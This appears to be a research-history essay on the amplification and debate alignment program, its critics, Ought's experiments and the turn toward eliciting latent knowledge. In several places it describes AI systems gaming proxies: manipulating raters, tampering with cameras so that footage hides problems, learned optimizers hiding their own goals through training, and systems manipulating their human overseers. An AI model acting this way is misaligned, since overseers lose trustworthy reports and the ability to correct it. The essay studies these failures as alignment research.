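# What moved the amplification and debate program toward eliciting latent knowledge

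## What the program proposed, and what changed between 2018 and 2021

Iterated amplification and debate are two methods for training AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge without help. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and several colleagues, most of them at the AI company OpenAI, worked on both from roughly 2016 to 2020. Both methods belong to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as their operators intend. They are similar enough in aim and structure to treat as one program. Christiano, whom the EA Forum lists as a former head of OpenAI's language model alignment team, left the company in January 2021. That December, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit he had founded after leaving, published a report on a different problem, eliciting latent knowledge.

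Several earlier events might explain the shift. Outside critics had raised objections, two groups had run experiments, Christiano had written about a gap he himself saw in the program, and he had left the company where he did much of the work. Weighing these explanations requires some understanding of what the program proposed.

### Why an abler system is hard to supervise

Machine learning needs a training signal, a way to score a system's behaviour so that training can raise the score. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. For some tasks, such as playing Go, a computer program can supply it by applying the rules to determine who won. For others, a person can supply it by labelling an image or judging how well a car drove. Still other tasks, such as designing a transit system or securing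 a large computer network, are too complex for one person to demonstrate or grade well.

One could wait to see how well the transit system works, but in this example each data point would arrive with a ten-year delay. The usual way to avoid the delay is to use a proxy, such as reported user satisfaction instead of long-term benefit. A system that optimises hard for reported satisfaction may learn to keep up false appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

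*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes the same difficulty as a series of levels. At the lowest level, a person can show the system what to do. At the next, the person cannot perform the task but recognises success, as with a robot doing a backflip. Above that, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. A second system could point out the flaw, but its criticism may have a flaw of its own, and so on. The program uses "overseer" for the human, with or without AI help, whose judgment supplies the training signal. Amplification and debate both try to strengthen the overseer as the system grows stronger.

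The group did not settle for a simpler method because it also needed its assistants to be competitive. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes the goal as building assistants of any level of power that remain competitive with unaligned ones. A method is competitive if it costs only slightly more than the unaligned alternative and performs almost as well. Forbidding an AI to do anything its overseer cannot already check would be simpler, but it would fail this requirement.

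### One question under amplification

Irving and colleagues use the question "Where should I go on vacation?" to explain debate. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, applied it to amplification as well in an interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research.

Amplification begins with a person, H, and a model, X, which at first answers at random. H breaks a question into subquestions. To decide where to travel, for example, H might ask which climates they like, how much the flights cost, and whether they need a passport and have one ready. Copies of X answer these subquestions, and H uses the answers to pick a destination. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^{H}(X)$ for the group made up of H and the copies. Training then adjusts X to predict the group's answer to the original question in one step, without help. The next round uses copies of the improved X.

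In the first rounds the copies contribute nothing, and X learns only what H can answer alone, such as the price of a particular flight. Once X can give these simple answers, H can combine them into slightly better ones, which X then learns. The group stays a little ahead of the single model, which keeps learning from it. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes the simplest version as repeatedly training a model M to imitate Amp(M), the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to M.

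To reduce the human time needed, the 2018 implementation adds a second model, H′. It learns from transcripts of the form $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \ldots, Q_k, A_k, A)$ to predict which subquestion H will ask next and how H will combine the answers. H′ then stands in for H and produces the question-and-answer pairs that X trains on.

The process defines a good vacation only implicitly, through how H weighs cost against climate. The hope was that X would learn such value judgments along with the skill. The key assumption is that a person coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. Even if ten copies do only 10% better than one, they still provide a useful signal, but every round has to bring some gain.

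The paper's experiments covered five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. Amplification learned all five almost as quickly as ordinary training on the correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 worked decompositions per task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. However, a hand-written algorithm played the part of H, and by the paper's own account the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the idea as being in its "very early stages".

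HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH", is the idealised limit of amplification: a person who can consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, without end. On the vacation question, one copy looks up flights, another looks up climates, and each may delegate part of its work. The case for trusting the result is that everyone in the tree is a human trying to give a good answer. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that such a tree could also do hard intellectual work. Ought (2018), a non-profit set up to study this hypothesis, describes small pieces of cognitive work done by individuals "who don't know the big picture". If some kinds of thinking cannot be divided this way, HCH will be bad at them, and so will amplification.

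### The same question under debate

In a debate, two AIs, usually copies of one model, compete to convince a human judge. In Irving and colleagues' example, Alice and Bob are asked where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge then picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, and the training process uses the result to adjust the model. After training, debates are no longer needed, because the model's opening answer is the output.

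The judge never hears most of the relevant considerations, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. If Alice switched from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because Bob's answer had already beaten Alaska. The full tree of arguments and counterarguments is too large to show to anyone, but a strong opponent will attack the weakest branch, so a claim that survives the attack is probably sound elsewhere too. Barnes adds that a single transcript is evidence only if the losing side played well.

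The method depends on what "AI safety via debate" calls its central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper supports this with an analogy to complexity theory and one small machine experiment. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit that the judge, an image classifier, could not see. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels chosen in debate. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The liar had to commit to one false digit in advance. Without that rule, the honest side won only 74.4% of six-pixel games and 59.7% of four-pixel games. The paper also reports that lying was extremely difficult in an informal version with human players and photographs of cats and dogs.

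*AI Safety via Debate* (2018) reports that debate grew out of an attempt to understand amplification better, and the two methods differ less than they seem to. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats debate, amplification and factored cognition as closely related. The main practical difference is who finds the key subquestion. In standard amplification, a person or a model imitating that person has to think of it, while in debate the opponent does, and the opponent may be much more capable. Debate is also easier to test with people. Barnes points out that simulating an HCH tree with 30 nodes takes 30 participants who each know nothing about the rest of the tree, whereas a debate takes two debaters and a judge.

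### What had changed by the end of 2021

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, begins with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning algorithm uses these predictions to search for actions that lead to futures that look good on camera. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that the footage shows nothing wrong. The model's predictions may take the tampering into account, in which case the model in a sense "knows" about it. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the model to report such facts rather than what a human looking at the screen would believe. ARC sees the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

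Amplification and debate strengthen an overseer in the hope that it will keep up with the model. ELK assumes that the model has information the overseer lacks and looks for a way to extract it. Months before the ELK report appeared, Barnes was already explaining debate through Christiano's idea that an alignment technique should let people know everything the model knows, so the method changed more than the goal. The new approach also brought a stricter standard of proof, the worst-case method, which rejects any alignment algorithm if someone can tell a plausible story of how it would fail severely.

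The main events, in order:

- January 2016: Christiano publishes a short definition of HCH.
- September 2016: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, to study human oversight of AI; the notice is Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*.
- March 2018: Ought publishes a review of the technical background to factored cognition.
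- May 2018: Irving, Christiano and Amodei release the debate paper.
- October 2018: Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei release the amplification paper.
- November 2018: *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), from the AI company DeepMind, lists open questions about debate.
- December 2018: Ought reports on its first multi-person experiments and describes them as exploratory, with no substantial evidence yet for or against factored cognition.
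- November 2019: *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* offers a formal model of debate.
- 2020: Barnes and Christiano publish a progress report on debate.
- 2020: A second write-up describes obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a fatal error that neither debater can locate; the bibliography of *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) gives the year for both texts.
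- End of January 2021: Christiano leaves OpenAI.
- Early April 2021: In the AXRP interview, Barnes says that she no longer works on debate and now thinks it "significantly less powerful than we were hoping".
- 26 April 2021: Christiano's *Announcing the Alignment Research Center* (2021) introduces ARC, with himself as its only researcher, working on theory.
- 14 December 2021: ARC publishes the ELK report, a date recorded on LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* page.

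### How to judge what caused the turn

The order of events is the natural place to start because it can rule out some causes. An objection that reached Christiano only after he had changed his mind can't be the reason he changed it. But the order can't establish a cause. Critics of the program were writing throughout the period, and almost all of their objections came before 2021, so an objection's timing is only weak evidence that it changed his mind.

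The proponents of debate had already published worries similar to those the DeepMind paper raised. The debate paper lists ten "reasons to worry", including that judges may believe whatever they want to hear, that they may not follow a long argument, and that training an AI to be convincing sounds dangerous. Six months later, the DeepMind paper asked whether debate works beyond claims that are easy to check, and whether people can judge debaters who are better than they are at persuasion and deception. It can hardly have introduced Irving and his co-authors to these problems. At most, it could have made the problems seem more urgent to them, which is much harder to detect.

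Credit is more direct evidence, and it should count for a good deal when a proponent names a particular objection or result and says which part of the plan it made untenable. General thanks to critics count for less, because people also thank one another for conversations that changed nothing. The absence of credit is weaker evidence still, because few researchers record where each doubt came from.

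The remaining test is to compare people who had the same information. If obfuscated arguments were reason enough to abandon debate, others who understood the problem should have abandoned it too. Irving, for one, did not. The 2024 paper's bibliography includes a 2023 debate paper that he wrote with two coauthors. This difference suggests that the result had its effect only in combination with something else, such as a stricter standard for what counts as a solution, or a change of employer.

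The evidence has weaknesses that none of these tests can fix. Much of it is Christiano's own recollection. He is the best witness to his reasons, but he gave some of his accounts after the new direction had taken shape, when the steps that led to it would have looked more orderly than they were. Barnes is a useful check because she spoke in April 2021, eight months before the ELK report appeared. But she was a close colleague of Christiano's and described part of her outlook as his idea, so her account is not independent of his.

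One of the debate rules came out of private conversations, which Barnes described in an interview. She wanted a way to hold a debater to what it had meant earlier in the argument but could not make it work. She mentioned this to Christiano, who mentioned it to Chelsea Voss, who knew of a similar mechanism from complexity theory and solved the problem by suggesting that the question be put to a saved copy of the debater that has not seen what came later. Without the interview, a reader of the published rules would have little chance of reconstructing this history. Objections presumably spread the same way. The EA Forum's page on Christiano points to compiled lists of his discussions with two critics, Wei Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but these lists can only cover what someone wrote down. An objection's publication date is thus the latest date by which it existed, and its target may have heard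 it years before.

An outsider here is a person or group that neither wrote the program's work nor collaborated on it. Wei Dai and Yudkowsky are therefore outsiders, while Barnes is an insider even when she reports bad news.

Two cases fall between internal and outside criticism. Ought was a separate organisation with its own staff and experiments, but Christiano sat on its board, and the Alignment Forum's *Ought* page lists a post in which he explained why its work mattered and how to help. A disappointing result from Ought would have come from a partner testing Christiano's hypothesis, not from a sceptic. Irving is the harder case. He came up with debate and is the corresponding author of the paper that lists ten ways it might fail. He also discussed both his optimism and his pessimism about it in the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving*.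 His doubts are internal to the program by any definition, and counting them as outside critique would credit the critics with a founder's work.

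## Outside objections from Yudkowsky, Wei Dai and others

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI alignment, questioned Christiano at length about amplification before publishing his doubts. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) is a summary he wrote on 16 March 2018, seven months before the amplification paper appeared. It was published with Christiano's replies between its paragraphs. Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the proposal. His general complaint was that the plan had too many free variables. When he raised a difficulty, Christiano's answer would resolve it but, in Yudkowsky's view, make another worse. He could not find a version of the plan in which everything worked at once.

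Christiano called the difficulties legitimate and largely accepted Yudkowsky's account of them, though not his account of what Christiano currently believed. But he disputed how hard they were. He had the impression that Yudkowsky thought they were about as hard as solving alignment from scratch, and he didn't clearly understand why Yudkowsky thought so.

Christiano also disputed that MIRI had a better approach. Its agent foundations research studies in the abstract how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, handle uncertainty about logic and so on. He thought that most of the core difficulties in his own approach would also apply to this research, and that working on it looked like "procrastinating on the key difficulties". He could see it helping mainly if researchers gave up large-scale machine learning, which he would consider only once he was quite pessimistic about solving the problems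 directly. In 2018 he was not that pessimistic, and wrote that he had seen continuous and significant progress.

### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Amplification builds a capable system out of many weaker helpers. Yudkowsky's first objection was that good intentions in the helpers do not guarantee good intentions in the system, because an agent's alignment extends only as far as its understanding. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a person in a room who speaks only English and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. From outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, though the person does not. Yudkowsky argued that this person cannot make the room's Chinese express their own wishes, even about what to order in a restaurant.

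Christiano once described an amplified system to Yudkowsky as people who each live for a single day and pass around one another's phone numbers, without any of them knowing the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". He saw no reason why the bureaucracy should inherit its members' values if it came to understand something that none of them understood.

Christiano replied that he was not relying on the principle Yudkowsky attacked. He thought a system goes wrong because particular optimisation pressures push it that way, so he wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability but not harmful optimisation, and repeat. A commenter objected that such pressure obviously exists, since even ordinary employees have aims that differ from their employers'. Christiano answered that he had stated a goal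 and had not claimed to have reached it. He said the pressure might return if the humans deliberately optimised to stay competitive, if some ideas spread through the group because they were good at spreading, or if a person occasionally started scheming towards their own ends.

This reply gives Yudkowsky the narrower assumption he had asked for, but the assumption is demanding, because someone now has to check at every round that no harmful optimisation has entered a system that no member sees whole. Another reader offered a milder comparison with companies, which achieve things that no employee could achieve or fully understand, yet are only moderately misaligned, partly because executives keep a rough overview. This comparison helps Christiano only if an amplified system can also keep such an overview, and the one-day workers with their phone numbers did not have one.

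Yudkowsky also objected to Christiano's use of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a model of amplification. AlphaGo searches through possible moves, trains a network to predict what the search will find, and then searches again with the better network. Yudkowsky pointed out that the rules of Go correct this loop by determining who won. He imagined a different Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, but only up to a limit. Training another network to directly produce the first one's later states would not improve play beyond that limit, because no outside score exists to correct either network. Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a human think for as long as they liked. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that humans, even with only a short time each, would eventually converge on good enough answers.

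There is little reason to think the objection about parts and wholes caused the later turn toward eliciting latent knowledge. Christiano conceded the general principle, showed no sign that it was new to him, and answered with an argument that did not depend on it.

### The Hessian-free optimisation example

Christiano had asked for a specific task that his kind of system could not do. Yudkowsky asked how any number of copies of one person could invent Hessian-free optimisation if each copy started the day knowing only arithmetic, could learn algebra by evening, and then ceased to exist. This technique trains neural networks using the second derivatives of the error without writing out the full table of them. Yudkowsky chose it because no everyday metaphor conveys it well enough for someone to build with it, whereas acceleration gives people a feel for a second derivative. He thought the copies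 could succeed only by blindly running a larger program, like an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. Their good intentions would then be irrelevant, because they couldn't tell whether the invention served good or evil.

Christiano proposed running the experiment. The literal version was impossible because inventing algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018, but he thought people could break down tasks that looked even harder to him. He wanted Yudkowsky to say in advance which simpler tasks he expected to fail.

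One commenter doubted that a group could work out how to upload a human mind unless someone did at least a year of continuous scientific reasoning. Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists who thought for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist who thought for a year. The commenter conceded that they probably could and narrowed his claim. He argued that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could not match one scientist with a week, unless they became "human transistors" in a machine none of them understood, because ten minutes, unlike a week, is too short to absorb what others have found and add to it.

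Christiano replied that no single person needs to hold all the knowledge. If a theory is whatever satisfies two constraints, one person can be responsible for the first and another for the second. A group could replace sudden insight with a brute-force search through possible solutions, as long as it could judge the candidates safely. He admitted that this search is itself a powerful optimisation, which may find a "solution" that works by attacking the judges.

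Another commenter thought the real obstacle was the amount of context that researchers carry. In many scientific problems, a newcomer might spend the whole week catching up and then be replaced by another newcomer. Christiano answered that the group could be this inefficient because only the model trained on its answers has to compete with other AI systems. His answer left open whether the work can be divided at all, and he acknowledged that whether so much context can be spread over many people was "what we want to figure out".

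In the same thread, Christiano said he expected good demonstrations "relatively soon", within something like one to two years, that people can break such tasks into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. Two years later, a reader asked whether these had appeared. Christiano didn't think they had, and said that work on easier questions, including some in physics, was making reasonable progress but much more slowly than he had hoped. He invited the reader to check again in a year and to count a further lack of progress as additional evidence.

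The forecast and its failure make this the easiest of Yudkowsky's objections to trace, but they don't show that he was the source of the doubt. Ought published its background review on factored cognition in the same month he wrote his summary, and it already existed to study how reasoning could be divided up. Christiano's account of what he learned from the delay also gives little reason to credit the objection. He wrote in 2020 that he had updated "mostly about people, institutions, and getting things done", and added that others should draw their own conclusions. He blamed the slow progress more on organisation than on a limit to what people can decompose. Ought's experiments are better evidence on whether such a limit exists than the Hessian-free example, which nobody could test.

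### Inexact imitation and X-and-only-X

The part of amplification Yudkowsky liked most was its idea of imitating people exactly. A perfect copy of a decent person is as decent as the original, whereas a system trained to win a person's approval may learn to get it by trickery. He called the problem that exact imitation would avoid "X-and-only-X". Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to run the program and check that it does X, solving cubes, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as varying the computer's memory activity in a way that sends mobile phone signals. A developer who doesn't care about safety can train on the easy check alone. Yudkowsky thought it extremely plausible that extra work of this general kind would add two years to a careful team's development time.

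An exact copy of a person would add no hidden signals, because the person would not. Yudkowsky thought that how quickly an inexact copy lost this protection depended on the kind of error. A copy that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points would still be fairly safe, if one knew for certain that this was the only difference. A copy that was only close to him by some numerical measure of its outputs would lose the protection quickly against a clever adversary. A copy that no human could tell apart from a human would offer no protection against anything a human cannot detect, which "covers an enormous amount of lethal territory".

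Yudkowsky argued that developers could not simply insist on perfect imitation either, because imitating people exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that could beat Shusaku, the nineteenth-century master, than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A machine able to imitate people perfectly would probably be smarter than any of them, so the plan would need a dangerous superintelligence before it could begin.

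Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was not plausible and said he had never counted on it. He proposed to deal with X-and-only-X through informed oversight and techniques for worst-case performance. In informed oversight, a smarter agent would oversee a weaker one, with enough insight into its thinking to tell when an action had an undesirable side effect. The overseer could get that insight, for example, by sharing weights between the weaker agent and a second model that generates explanations. The worst-case techniques would find situations where an agent is especially likely to behave badly, prove that it won't behave badly, or explain its internals well enough to show why it won't. He said both were hard problems that would need solving even if amplification worked, but he saw no reason yet to be "super pessimistic" about either.

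Christiano then said he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed" if Yudkowsky could convince him that either informed oversight or reliability was impossible. Such statements are rare in debates of this kind, and this one is useful because it lets us check later whether either was shown to be impossible, and by whom. Yudkowsky's post does not try to show that either is impossible. The idea in the exchange that most resembles eliciting latent knowledge, giving the overseer a view into the model's own thinking, comes from Christiano. It was part of his work on the open problem of knowledge the overseer cannot check, which he was pursuing without Yudkowsky's prompting.

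Between his earlier conversations with Yudkowsky and the written exchange, Christiano dropped the technique of training about a million different predictors of human behaviour in the hope that at least one would be honest. Whenever the predictors disagreed, a real human would be asked, and the predictors that had been wrong would be discarded. Yudkowsky objected that this multiplies the computation required by a million. He also estimated that exposing a patient group of dishonest predictors, each placing tiny bets on false messages, could take about 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day.

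Christiano wrote that he had since become quite pessimistic about large ensembles and more optimistic about verification and transparency. His stated reasons do not match Yudkowsky's criticism well. He thought Yudkowsky was wrong about the number of samples needed, and guessed that a small, fixed number per bad predictor would be enough. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable, but he had ideas for avoiding it, such as representing the predictors implicitly within one model. The problem he named was that a million predictors probably would not be enough. Both men concluded that large ensembles are doomed, but partly for different reasons. Christiano was also less willing to accept a slowdown. He thought even a tenfold slowdown was almost totally doomed, while Yudkowsky would have been interested in a method that ran twenty times slower than its rivals.

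Yudkowsky objected to the agenda as a whole, judging that it could not produce an aligned powerful AI unless one already had an aligned superintelligence. He was still excited by Christiano's thinking, recommended giving him as much money as he said he could use, and wished Christiano knew how to use more. Christiano remarked that nobody claimed to be done, and that the question was which directions were most promising.

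Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, sorted the post into four challenges. He was worried about two of them, the difficulty of dividing up work and the difficulty of imperfect imitation. He was optimistic that experiments would settle the first. On the second, he had some hope for informed oversight if researchers had strong tools for interpreting networks, but much less if they had to rely on other methods such as formal verification. None of the four challenges kept the amplification paper from being published five months after the post.

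### Learned optimizers

A training process selects whatever system scores well. A capable enough system may pursue a goal of its own, and that goal may differ from what the training rewarded. Researchers call such a system a learned optimizer; the 2018 exchange used the term "optimization daemon". This worry is more general than any of Yudkowsky's points about amplification, and it applies to the step in which the model X learns to reproduce the group's answers. A learned optimizer with a different goal could reproduce those answers faithfully for as long as training lasted.

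A commenter introduced the argument by quoting Yudkowsky's interview with podcaster Sam Harris. Yudkowsky compared gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to natural selection. Natural selection optimised humans for one thing, leaving as many copies of their genes as possible, but humans do not have this as an explicit goal and instead have hundreds of smaller ones. He expected the same result from any current method pushed far enough to produce general intelligence. He estimated that getting an advanced AI to do even one modest thing reliably, such as putting two identical strawberries on a plate without destroying the universe, would be 90% of the work, if not 99%.

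Christiano gave several reasons to think that developers could do better than evolution. First, evolution was not an attempt to produce robust goals. Developers would deliberately train the system in situations where the intended goal and its rivals would lead to different behavior, or where the system seems to be unobserved, and would use whatever they learned about its thinking to build harder tests. They could also use a system nearly as smart as the new one to guide its training, so the gap between overseer and trainee need not be large, even if amplification failed. And they would be aiming for something easier than a precise goal, which he compared to breeding an animal for docility. He thought there was a reasonable chance that humans could already breed docile superhumans with the basic methods they know. He found the opposing argument, which tends to assume a huge gap between overseer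 and trainee, really unconvincing and did not expect it to convince others. A reply to his comment accepted that his first point weakens the analogy with evolution.

Christiano held on to much of this optimism in 2019. In an interview that August, summarised in AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*, he was more hopeful than MIRI about using verification and interpretability to make sure that a system's internal aims match its training. He said his views might change depending on whether future AIs become deceptive and how they respond to simple oversight. Some of his reasons for broader optimism about AI's consequences did not depend on gradient descent. One, according to the transcript, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, was that a person should start out doubting that any given problem will reduce the value of the future by as much as 10%.

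By the spring of 2021, Christiano's emphasis had shifted. He held an open question session on LessWrong, *AMA* (2021), on 30 April and 1 May, days after he announced ARC. Asked for the most important thing alignment researchers had learned in ten years, he tentatively suggested the intuitions and arguments about learned optimizers. He explained that a system can perform well in training regardless of what it is trying to do, and that this becomes easier as it grows more capable and knowledgeable. He didn't think anyone really understood what was going on, but he said people were now looking for the problem and would probably notice it sooner than if they had worked purely by experiment. At the extreme, he said, experiment alone might miss it entirely.

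He had also become less hopeful about verification, one of the defences he had named to Yudkowsky. Asked whether he was still as optimistic as in the AI Impacts interview, he said that his view had not changed much, but that a fairly simple verification method had turned out to be competitive with more sophisticated ones. This suggested that the sophisticated methods might not be addressing the hard part, and he knew of no promising new ideas. He called this a "somewhat negative update". For the time being he was working on alignment where no single decision carries high stakes, partly because the robustness problem seemed to require a specification written as a neural network, and he thought it reasonable to be sceptical of that.

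There is therefore better evidence for the influence of the learned-optimizer argument than for that of any specific point in Yudkowsky's critique. The timing also fits, because Christiano had known the argument since at least 2018 and could have come to weigh it more heavily. But the argument can't explain why he chose the new problem. A system with hidden aims threatens a plan for extracting what a model knows as much as it threatens amplification, and Christiano had already said in 2018 that optimization daemons were a problem for every approach. If the argument influenced him, it probably moved him towards theory, since someone who believes that experiments could miss the most dangerous failure has a reason to look for failures through theory first. This is only a plausible reading, because Christiano did not draw that connection himself in the session.

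### Wei Dai and the overseer's limits

Wei Dai, an independent researcher who wrote mostly on LessWrong and related forums, asked Christiano a long series of questions about amplification. He repeatedly asked what a given step assumed about the human overseer, and rarely attacked the program as a whole.

One objection was that people are not secure systems. Yudkowsky also wrote that if a much smarter system tries to get approval from humans who each think for only a day, one should expect it to hack them. Christiano agreed that even aligned people could together end up carrying out unaligned optimisation. A possible defence is to limit how much each person sees, which the program called low-bandwidth oversight, because a very short message leaves little room for manipulation. Christiano spoke of humans who each receive fewer than 100 bits of input, roughly a dozen letters of plain text.

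Dai pointed out that splitting a task into fragments can make some human abilities unusable. Much of what people can do is learned through training, and they can use it only on the kind of input they trained on. A scientist, for example, may have to hold a whole hypothesis in mind to judge it. If nobody sees more than a fragment, that ability is lost, and no arrangement of the fragments can restore it. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano credited Dai with this point and called it a "tight impossibility argument". He accepted that in such a case amplification can recover the skill only by learning it again from scratch, and that where the skill rests on facts about the outside world, it has to gather those facts again.

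He then claimed instead that amplification did not have to preserve everything a person had learned, as long as it converged on a good policy for handling evidence. That policy could take in the lost facts as new data. The question became whether people who had never trained for a task would still be "universal", meaning that enough of them working together could eventually reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. This idea is broader than the universality he later demanded of an overseer, which compares the overseer's knowledge with the model's, but both concern what an overseer made of limited people can contain.

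Of all the outside objections, this one has the strongest claim to credit, because a proponent named the critic, restated the argument and identified something the method could not do. But its effect was limited. Christiano treated the result as a boundary within which the program could continue, and wrote in the same comment that he was happy to drop this kind of knowledge. Work on debate continued for another two years in his experiments with Irving and others.

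A second exchange concerned corrigibility, Christiano's term for an AI's disposition to be helpful and to keep its user in control. The plan relied heavily on corrigibility because helpers that are merely trying to be helpful might still work despite errors that would ruin helpers trying to pursue human values directly. Dai explained this to Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, who had criticised amplification without discussing corrigibility. Dai also cautioned that the advantage might be illusory, and that on closer study corrigibility might turn out to be as hard to learn as values. Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) then objected that even the smaller problem of making an AI's answers informative or accurate was unsolved. Christiano fully agreed that nobody had yet defined the concept precisely, if there was a useful one. He and his colleagues also had no training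 method that they believed would produce corrigibility.

That concession is larger than it looks, because the plan had no other obvious explanation for why the helpers would stay safe from one round to the next. But he was admitting that work remained, much as he had to Yudkowsky, and he did not say that this changed his plans.

In the 2021 session, a questioner worried that people inside an amplified system might put their own values ahead of the task, and that the model would learn to do the same. Christiano mostly did not consider this a major issue. He pictured the overseer as a real process, with contractors, discussions about labelling and supervisors who notice odd results, in which few decisions would depend on any one person's values. He thought the main question was whether outputs that machine learning had optimised hard enough could make the human part of the system behave malignly.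 Yudkowsky had raised nearly the same worry in 2018, and Christiano still did not treat it as fatal.

Dai thought questions like his were worth asking. His *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019) recommended commenting on other people's posts as a way of doing research that benefits both the commenter and the author. He knew of no organisation that explicitly supported researchers who spent much of their time this way, and suggested that perhaps some should, with money or status. A reader agreed that alignment research was shorter of ideas than of papers, but noted that many fields have plenty of ideas and need someone to work alone on showing which ones matter. Dai replied that his advice was not meant for everyone.

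Dai's record with Christiano gives some support to both of them. The impossibility argument required no laboratory, and it led a proponent to restate his claim more carefully. However, the acknowledgement is in parentheses in a comment under someone else's post, so anyone who looks only at formal publications could easily miss Dai's influence. An unknown number of similar debts must have gone unrecorded.

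### The question about his best critic

In Christiano's 2021 *AMA*, someone asked him who the best critic of his alignment research was and what they had been right about. An answer might have settled much of this, but neither the LessWrong thread nor the Alignment Forum copy contains one. He also did not answer a question about where, or from whom, he tended to get valuable insights other than through his own research.

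We can infer little from his not answering the question about critics. About 80 questions were waiting when he began, and he said only that he vaguely hoped to write something for each. He also skipped questions about which research in the past five years had felt like the most significant progress and about whom he admired. He may have passed over the one about critics because his answer was "nobody in particular", because ranking colleagues is awkward, or because he ran out of time.

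Christiano was also asked what work he was proudest of. One of his two candidates was a sequence of theoretical steps that led from his early work on informed oversight and on agents that act on human approval to iterated amplification. Later he gained a "clear picture of the limits" of that method and started his current project. He said some of these steps had been really hard at the time, though basically all of them now felt obvious. He mentioned no critic in this account. When asked about his main research mistake, he described dismissing imitation learning, along with nearly all machine learning approaches, between 2012 and 2014. He discovered the error himself while writing up more carefully why he thought those approaches were doomed.

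Christiano had listened to the objections. He thought he could state Yudkowsky's view of alignment, in terms Yudkowsky would accept, at least nearly as well as anyone not then employed at MIRI. He also credited MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the wider community with broad arguments about risk and deception that would help developers notice strange behaviour and pause. But he said that MIRI's reasons for expecting machine learning to produce goal-directed systems were hard to articulate and had not been written up well, if at all.

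He remained unpersuaded on the central matter. He thought there was about a 50-50 chance of finding an algorithm for aligning powerful systems that looks on paper as though it should just work. He said most of the people around him were much more doubtful but glad to see him try.

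## Ought's experiments on dividing up reasoning

Christiano had answered Yudkowsky's Hessian-free optimisation challenge by proposing an experiment on something easier. Ought, a non-profit on whose board he sat, ran the experiments closest to that proposal. From 2018 to the end of 2019, it gave people small pieces of a larger problem to test whether their combined work could solve it. *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation*, a notice about the last of these experiments, gives the goal as learning whether amplification, debate and related approaches are viable. The experiments used no machine learning.

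### Relay programming

Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the amplification paper, came up with the idea for the first design. His example was a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, which asks for the smallest cube number whose digits can be rearranged to make exactly five cubes. He was 75% confident that he could solve it alone in five hours, but doubted he would get far in ten minutes. The design was meant to test what a chain of people could do with ten minutes each.

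*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans) describes the version that Ought ran from September to November 2018. The first player received a Project Euler problem, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and code. The relay ended when someone computed the right answer. In 48 hours of work, 103 volunteer programmers started 40 problems and solved four. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

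This is less clearly a failure than it looks, because the 48 hours of work were spread over 40 problems. That is an average of 72 minutes each, less than one person would have needed for the hardest ones. Ought noted at the time that some of the participants could not have solved the problems alone. The experiment had no comparison group of solo programmers, and Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay with inexperienced players is "probably less efficient".

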